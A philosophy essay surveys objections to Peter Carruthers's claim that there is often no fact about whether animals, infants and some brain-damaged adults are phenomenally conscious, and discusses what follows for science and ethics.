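In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (2020), Birch accuses Carruthers of applying a double standard to the ordinary concept of consciousness, though he does not object to indeterminacy as such. The concept seems to imply both that consciousness does not come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Carruthers assumes that no scientific discovery could make us accept degrees of consciousness, yet he expects us to accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature is conscious.

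Michel agrees with Birch, and says that if he had to give up one of the two intuitions, he would accept that consciousness comes in degrees. Carruthers writes in the book that a theory of human consciousness doesn't have to fit our intuitions about animals, because those intuitions vary so widely. Michel replies that this misses the point, because people who disagree about which animals are conscious probably still agree that there is an answer.

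Carruthers could defend the difference in treatment by appealing to introspection. A person can notice that none of her experiences is in between conscious and unconscious, but she can't learn by introspection whether there is a fact of the matter about bees. This reply also weakens the premise, because if introspection gives no evidence about bees, it can't show that a bee's states are never in between.

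Simon proposes a more careful version of the all-or-nothing condition, on which each state with content in a determinately conscious being is either determinately conscious or determinately not. This removes an apparent conflict between saying that consciousness is all-or-nothing and saying that there is often no fact about it. He worries that introspection may not support even this version. And since it applies only to determinately conscious beings, someone who thinks that fish are slightly conscious could accept it.

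Accepting that consciousness comes in degrees would still not give definite answers, because there would be no settled way to rank the three invented species. Instead of using a single scale, one could ask what kind of consciousness each animal has, as the same reader of Carruthers's post suggested, and describe its perception, feelings, imagination and introspection separately. Carruthers would welcome these descriptions but say that the word "consciousness" adds nothing to them.

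Barcellos argues that Carruthers's own theory commits him to degrees of consciousness. If consciousness is nothing but broadcast representational content, and representational content comes in degrees, then so does consciousness. Barcellos borrows an example from Tye: the word "meat" once meant anything edible and slowly came to mean flesh, so for a time it didn't definitely mean either. For nonconceptual content, he points out that neurons in the visual cortex represent a line if they track it under normal conditions, and conditions can be more or less normal. He also cites an ambiguous drawing that people see first as a rat and then as a man, and says the change is gradual.

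These examples show at most that it can be unclear what a state represents. There might still be a definite fact about whether the brain broadcasts that state, just as a radio station can definitely transmit a garbled message. Carruthers already accepts that the contents of experience can be indeterminate.

Barcellos's evolutionary argument is harder to dismiss. Wings evolved gradually, and some ancestral limbs were neither clearly wings nor clearly not. Carruthers accepts that what a state represents depends on its biological function, so representation should have borderline cases too. If it can be unclear whether a state represents anything, it can also be unclear whether the state is conscious. But the borderline cases are probably in the distant ancestors of animals with brains like ours, and Carruthers already denies that there is a fact about creatures much closer to us. The argument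 makes it harder to claim that consciousness itself could never have borderline cases, but it gives little reason to doubt that an adult human's experiences are all definitely conscious.

### Could animals share the core of the workspace?

Birch also objects to the way Carruthers compares animals with us. He thinks Carruthers is too quick to dismiss the possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcast mechanism that a wide range of animals determinately share. If so, a monkey and a person might both be conscious even though the broadcast reaches different consumer systems in each.

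Most workspace theorists seem to see it this way. Black notes that Baars and Dehaene extend the theory to other animals, and suggests they have in mind a core set of functions and consumer systems. He complains that Carruthers never addresses how far his view departs from theirs. Dehaene and Naccache still hold that, in humans "and other animals", the entry of information into the workspace is what we call being conscious of it.

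Dehaene and Naccache say explicitly that they mean access consciousness, and they suspect that people who ask for something further are dualists without realising it. Carruthers also thinks there is no further property. But he is asking whether a concept that people form by attending to their own experience applies to a monkey, and defining "conscious" in functional terms isn't enough to answer that.

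Michel shares Carruthers's doubts about a core set of workspace features that are essential to consciousness. It isn't clear which features these would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this in animals without already knowing which animals are conscious. Attention and working memory, two obvious candidates, may not be determinately present or absent either.

Michel mostly doubts that we could identify the core, but Birch needs only the possibility that it exists. So Carruthers has to say that even a sharply defined core, found in every vertebrate, would not be what phenomenal concepts refer to. He does say this, on the ground that the core alone would not produce the hard problem. But that is a reason to include higher-order thought in an explanation of why consciousness puzzles people, much as a telescope helps explain how astronomers came to wonder about Saturn's rings. It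 doesn't follow that higher-order thought is part of the state that puzzles them, any more than the telescope is part of the rings.

### What fixes the reference of "this"?

Carruthers can still rely on the premise that use alone fixes reference. Birch and Barcellos object with a dilemma, which Barcellos presents as a problem about intentions. Suppose people's intentions fix what their phenomenal concepts refer to. Someone in pain intends to refer to how the pain feels, not to information in a global workspace, so her concept would refer to phenomenal properties, and qualia irrealism would be false. If intentions don't fix reference, Carruthers can't exclude natural kinds on the ground that nobody intends to refer to them.

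The first half of this dilemma is weak. A person who intends to refer to the stuff in her glass can refer to H2O without having heard of hydrogen. In the same way, if the feeling of her pain is broadcast content, she can refer to that content by intending to refer to how her pain feels. But the water example makes the other half more troubling for Carruthers, because it shows that a concept can refer to a kind its user has never thought of.

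Carruthers could say that dispositions-to-judge, rather than intentions, fix the reference. Barcellos finds him unclear on this, since Carruthers appeals to intentions in some passages of the book and to dispositions in others. Barcellos adds that dispositions may differ from person to person. A panpsychist who enjoys an ice cream and thinks "this is pleasant" may think she is referring to an intrinsic quality of all matter, while a dualist has something non-physical in mind. Barcellos also cites survey evidence that the intuitions behind the hard problem are less common among laypeople than philosophers assume. The ice cream example doesn't show much, because people with opposite theories of an experience can still be referring to the same experience. If their dispositions did differ, there would be more indeterminacy, though some of it would then affect human beings.

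Simon questions whether use alone could fix the reference of any concept. He cites Kripke's work on rule-following. Someone who has learned to add has a finite set of dispositions, including dispositions to make mistakes, and these fit many strange functions as well as addition. Yet we take her to mean addition. Reference magnetism, a theory Simon attributes to Theodore Sider, explains this by saying that some candidates are more natural than others and that concepts tend to refer to the more natural ones. Phenomenal concepts could then refer to the most salient natural kind in the vicinity of human broadcasting, even though nobody uses them with a natural kind in mind. There would be a fact about whether the monkey is conscious, though we might not know what it is.

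Simon doesn't need to prove that magnetism is true. If it might be, Carruthers must argue against it before he can infer from the gaps in our usage that there is no fact of the matter. But magnetism settles the question only if one candidate is clearly more natural than the rest. Simon says that, for all we know, the most natural candidate could be the attention-like networks that centre a mind or the brain loops behind Block's fragile short-term memory. If several candidates were equally natural, phenomenal concepts would be like the name of the Ash, which could apply equally well to either of the two streams. A clearly more natural candidate would be like a stream ten times the size of the other, which we could reasonably say the villagers had been naming all along.

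## The counterfactual argument, and how far the conclusion reaches

Carruthers calls his second argument the positive semantic argument. He starts from a proposed truth condition rather than from gaps in how we use phenomenal concepts. The condition states what would make it true that another creature has a state like one's own, and he then tries to apply it to animals.

Carruthers introduces the argument with an analogy in *The Positive Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog. Someone about to move to a new city visits a neighbourhood and exclaims that this is the sort of neighbourhood where she should live. Several properties prompt the remark, perhaps including the trees, the small shops and the quiet, but she couldn't list them all. She then wonders whether another neighbourhood is also of this sort. No expert can tell her, because her use of "this sort" doesn't follow any public rule.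 Carruthers suggests that the answer is yes if someone with exactly her dispositions-to-judge would judge, on seeing the second neighbourhood, that it is of that sort too.

Carruthers treats experience in the same way. According to Simon, the book uses "this-E" for the most general phenomenal concept, covering experience of any kind. Suppose a woman asks whether some creature has states that are this-E. On Carruthers's account, the answer is yes if the creature would judge that some of its states are this-E if it had the dispositions-to-judge that underlie her own use of the concept.

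If she asks about her brother, the answer is straightforward because he can already think about his own perceptual states. Giving him her dispositions would hardly change him, and he would judge that he has states of this kind.

If someone asks whether a monkey has states like hers, she has to imagine it with her own dispositions, and therefore with the ability to reflect explicitly on its own perceptual states. But then she is no longer imagining a monkey's mind. Carruthers concludes that we cannot evaluate the condition for the monkey as it actually is, so there is no fact of the matter about whether it has such states.

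Barcellos points out that the counterfactual argument does not assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing, so critics who answer the negative argument by accepting degrees of consciousness still have to answer this one. The counterfactual argument does assume that there are no qualia. Carruthers says that if experiences had intrinsic felt properties, the question about the monkey would have a clear meaning, because the monkey would either have a state with the same property or not.

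### The goldfish

Philosophers usually evaluate a claim about what would have happened by imagining the situation most like the actual one in which the supposition is true. Simon applies this method to a goldfish. The smallest change that gives the fish human dispositions-to-judge also gives it a global workspace and the human ability to think about its own states. The altered fish would judge, correctly, that some of its states are this-E. By Carruthers's truth condition, the actual goldfish is therefore conscious, whatever is going on in its head. This makes the condition far too easy to meet, since the same reasoning would show that almost anything is conscious.

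Asking about a particular state doesn't help. Suppose the goldfish sees a flake of food. There may be several equally small ways to give it a humanlike mind. In one, the sight of the flake enters the new workspace and the fish judges it to be this-E, while in another the sight stays outside and the fish makes no such judgment. Neither version is closer to the actual goldfish, so nothing settles whether its perception of the flake is conscious.

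Simon finds it unclear whether Carruthers would accept these results or say that we cannot make sense of attributing consciousness to animals. In his blog post, Carruthers calls the condition "unevaluable", so he probably wouldn't count a goldfish as conscious just because an improved goldfish would be.

The results might instead show that Carruthers has chosen the wrong truth condition. Suppose someone defined a calm lake as one that a diver would find calm after jumping in. No lake would meet the definition, even though some lakes are calm. The definition fails because the diver disturbs the lake, and applying Carruthers's condition similarly alters the monkey's mind. The neighbourhood example doesn't have this problem, because judging the second neighbourhood doesn't change it.

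Carruthers can't likewise use a judge who is separate from the monkey, because people apply phenomenal concepts only to states that their own brains broadcast to the systems that make judgments. He could say that no better truth condition is available, but he would then have to rule out the alternatives, including the proposal that phenomenal concepts refer to a natural kind that monkeys share with us. The positive argument therefore depends on the same dispute about reference as the negative one.

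### Lacking the concept and lacking the experience

A reader of the blog post objected that the monkey may lack only the *concept* of phenomenal consciousness, not phenomenal consciousness itself. Carruthers replied that the concept is first-personal. He is thinking about phenomenal consciousness when he thinks, "When I die, all *this* will be gone." Asking whether a monkey has it means asking whether the monkey has states like *this*, and he thinks the counterfactual determines what would make the answer yes.

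This reply mostly repeats the truth condition that the reader was questioning. The second neighbourhood can be of the right sort without being able to judge anything, so it is unclear why a monkey must be able to judge its own states. Carruthers does better when he appeals to qualia irrealism. He can agree that a monkey has perceptual content that its brain broadcasts to memory and decision-making, and that the monkey has no concept of this content. He denies only that there is a further thing, the experience, that the monkey might also have.

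In *Mentes humanas y mentes animales*, a review of the book, Crelier and Marte (2021) object to the idea that phenomenal concepts are private. They draw on Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. If a person's dispositions alone determine what her concept applies to, she could never misapply it, and a concept that nobody can misapply seems to have no meaning. They think that people learn to use these concepts by directing one another's attention to aspects of experience, and can describe shades and tones fairly precisely. An animal without language might then show that it has phenomenal concepts by responding flexibly to very fine differences.

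Carruthers could answer that an animal distinguishing two similar reds is thinking about the colours, not about its experience of them. The point about error is harder for him to answer. Under his truth condition, whatever judgment a person's dispositions would produce is correct, but those dispositions presumably include some tendency to make mistakes.

### Infants and people with brain injuries

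The argument also applies to human infants. They can't reflect on their perceptual states either, so imagining an infant with an adult's dispositions means imagining a different mind. Carruthers accepts that there is no fact of the matter about whether infants are phenomenally conscious.

In the comments under *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a reader asked about adults with brain damage who can no longer understand language, who can't introspect, or who have akinetic mutism, in which a person is awake but hardly moves or speaks. The reader said we tend to regard such people as conscious if they show any ability to perceive their surroundings. Carruthers replied that what we tend to think is irrelevant, since people's intuitions vary so much that some attribute consciousness to plants or even subatomic particles. He thinks there is no fact about whether infants, young children and "some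 brain-damaged adults" are conscious. He added that this doesn't matter, because we can still find out what an infant perceives and thinks.

Carruthers did not say which brain-damaged adults he meant, and his two arguments may give different answers about them. Someone who has lost her speech but can still think about her own experiences seems to meet the counterfactual condition. Yet he told another reader that there is no fact of the matter outside "the mature-human set of consumer systems", and that set includes the system for verbal report. He could resolve this conflict by saying that only the ability to think about one's own experiences is essential. But then it would be less clear why a monkey without that ability isn't simply unconscious.

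Another reader asked why the conclusion should stop at animals. If there is no fact about whether a monkey is conscious, perhaps there is none about a lake or a mountain either. The counterfactual doesn't rule this out, since we can't evaluate what a mountain would judge if it had human dispositions. Carruthers can rule it out with his theory of consciousness, because a mountain has no perceptual content to broadcast. So he needs the theory as well as the counterfactual to say where the indeterminacy ends.

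Simon thinks Carruthers's view of infants conflicts with his claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing in human beings in general. If an infant's consciousness is not all-or-nothing, the claim is false of some human beings. If it is all-or-nothing even though there is no fact about whether the infant has it, then supporters of rival theories can say the same about their own unclear cases, and Carruthers can no longer reject their theories for producing them.

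Simon's narrower version of the condition avoids this problem because it covers only determinately conscious beings and so leaves out infants. But if Carruthers adopted it, he could no longer use the condition to deny that an infant or a monkey is conscious to some degree. He would then have to rely more on the positive argument.

### Could there be no fact about other adults?

Black argues that Carruthers's reasoning would also imply that there is no fact about whether other healthy adults are conscious. People differ, individually and across cultures, in how they think, perceive and move, and presumably their workspaces differ too. If there is no correct way to measure how closely a monkey's workspace resembles a woman's, there is no correct way to measure how closely her brother's does either. So although she would know that she was conscious, there would be no fact about whether her brother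 was.

Carruthers does not seem to have replied to Black in print. A list of his papers on consciousness at the University of Maryland ends with *Stop Caring about Consciousness* (2020), published the same year as Black's paper. But he could draw a reply from his positive argument. The brother may have a worse memory and speak another language, but he can think about his own experiences. The woman can imagine him with her dispositions without replacing his mind, so there is a fact of the matter about him.

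This reply works for most adults, but it leaves open how much ability to reflect is enough. Carruthers says that the counterfactual is true of "a normal fairly mature human". Children presumably develop the ability gradually, so there may be no definite age at which the counterfactual becomes true of them.

Black expects Carruthers to appeal to testimony instead. Scientists could ask people about their experiences and work out which abilities the people who report them have in common. Black answers that scientists also need to know who is *not* conscious, which they can't learn from testimony. He mentions Dehaene's view that a theory of consciousness should help doctors distinguish patients in a vegetative state from those who are minimally conscious, and from those who are fully aware but completely paralysed. Black concludes that a theory that applies to only some humans is unsatisfactory.

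This is probably too much to require of the theory. Its main evidence comes from comparing conscious and unconscious states within one person, which doesn't require an unconscious person. Carruthers would still have to tell some patients' families that there is no answer to whether the patient feels anything, and that he can only describe which mental functions remain.

### The bee and the human brain

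Michel challenges the comparison within one person. A bee's brain is the size of a sesame seed and has little room for broadcasting on a human scale, but it may sometimes broadcast information on a small scale. Carruthers says there is no fact about whether the bee is conscious. Michel points out that the human brain also contains many small-scale broadcasts, for instance in the dorsal visual stream, which guides movement, and in the upper midbrain. He asks whether there is a fact about whether each of these has a consciousness of its own.

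If there is a fact about whether a process in the human brain is unconscious, Michel asks why the same reasoning doesn't give us a fact about whether a bee is conscious. If there is no such fact about human brain processes, the workspace theory would lose its support, because its evidence comes from comparing conscious processes with unconscious ones.

Carruthers could say that the dorsal stream case differs from the bee case because the dorsal stream belongs to a person who already has the relevant dispositions. She can consider which of her states are like *this*, but the information in her dorsal stream never reaches the system she uses to do so, so it is definitely not among her conscious states. This answer doesn't require imagining her with a different mind, as an answer about the bee would.

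But this only shows that *she* isn't conscious of the information. Michel's question is whether the small-scale broadcast could be conscious separately from her, and its being inside her head doesn't settle that. Carruthers probably has to accept that there is no fact about this. The evidence would not disappear, as Michel claims it would, because researchers could still study why people can think "this" about some of their perceptual states and not others. But the concession would weaken Carruthers's case against rival theories. He objects that some of them count unconscious perception as conscious, and this objection requires the processes in question to be definitely unconscious.

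Other philosophers have raised the same problem about machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Carruthers and Papineau for the view that it could be neither true nor false that some AI systems are conscious. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) cite Carruthers on the difficulty of saying how closely a system must resemble the human workspace to be conscious. They try to settle this partly by imagining changes to a conscious person, such as a much larger working memory, and asking whether she would still be conscious.

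### What follows for science and ethics

Carruthers thinks that comparative psychologists would lose nothing by giving up the question of animal consciousness. He reached a similar conclusion in 2005, when he still thought that few animals were phenomenally conscious. He argued then that phenomenal consciousness might play almost no role in human thought, so its absence from animals might reflect only a trivial difference between how their minds and ours are built. He now argues that there is no extra property for animals to have or lack.

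In a post on his publisher's blog, OUPblog, Carruthers lists questions that would remain, such as how well animals plan for the long term and how closely their working memory resembles ours. In the comments under *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he goes further, saying that once we stop asking about consciousness, we have no special reason to study an animal's workspace rather than, for example, the networks that guide its movements, which work unconsciously in us. Researchers could keep all their experiments, but some would have to change what they study and why.

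The consequences for ethics seem more serious, because many people think we should care about animals only if they are conscious. Carruthers suggests on OUPblog that they think this because they base ethics on empathy. Empathising with an animal means imagining its experience from the inside, which makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that animal. Sympathy requires only that we understand what the animal wants and what it suffers from. We can see that a dog with a thorn in its paw is trying to end the state it is in, and we can want to help.

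This treats pain as a state with a certain function. Crelier and Marte explain that Carruthers separates pain into a location in the body, a tendency to produce physical changes and movement, and a negative value that makes it bad for the animal. He thinks all of these could occur without phenomenal consciousness. According to Simon, he also argues that a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, can understand preferences functionally and count those of animals.

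A hedonic utilitarian, who thinks that only felt pleasure and pain matter, cannot do this. Carruthers accepts that on this view there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad. Crelier and Marte think he underestimates how much would change, because hedonic utilitarianism is an important branch of utilitarianism and many ordinary people care about what animals feel. A hedonic utilitarian who accepted Carruthers's view of infants would also have to say that there is no fact about whether a baby's pain is bad.

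Simon asks why Carruthers doesn't go further and reject hedonic utilitarianism. Carruthers tells scientists that once they know all about an animal's mind, asking which of its states are conscious is misguided. Simon had expected him to tell moral philosophers the same thing, and to conclude that consciousness is not what matters morally. Instead, Carruthers argues only that some reasonable ethical theories don't depend on consciousness.

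Carruthers may have good reason to stop there. Sometimes there may be no fact about whether a person consented to something, but this doesn't show that consent is morally unimportant. He would need a separate argument about value to show that consciousness doesn't matter.

Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues that moral standing may depend on functional properties, and that consciousness may be enough for moral value without being necessary. He discusses a thought experiment in which God offers someone a life of extraordinary success in exchange for all his feelings, with his thinking left unchanged. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel says such a life would have no value for him. Levy isn't sure he agrees. In reply to the suggestion that consciousness makes achievements valuable by uniting them with the person, he asks why access consciousness couldn't do this instead.

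Carruthers could add that the offer makes no sense on his theory, because God couldn't remove the feelings without also changing the broadcasting that thinking depends on. But he couldn't use another of Levy's arguments, that consciousness is almost certainly widespread among vertebrates and so can't explain why human lives usually matter more than those of other animals. That argument assumes there is a fact about which vertebrates are conscious.
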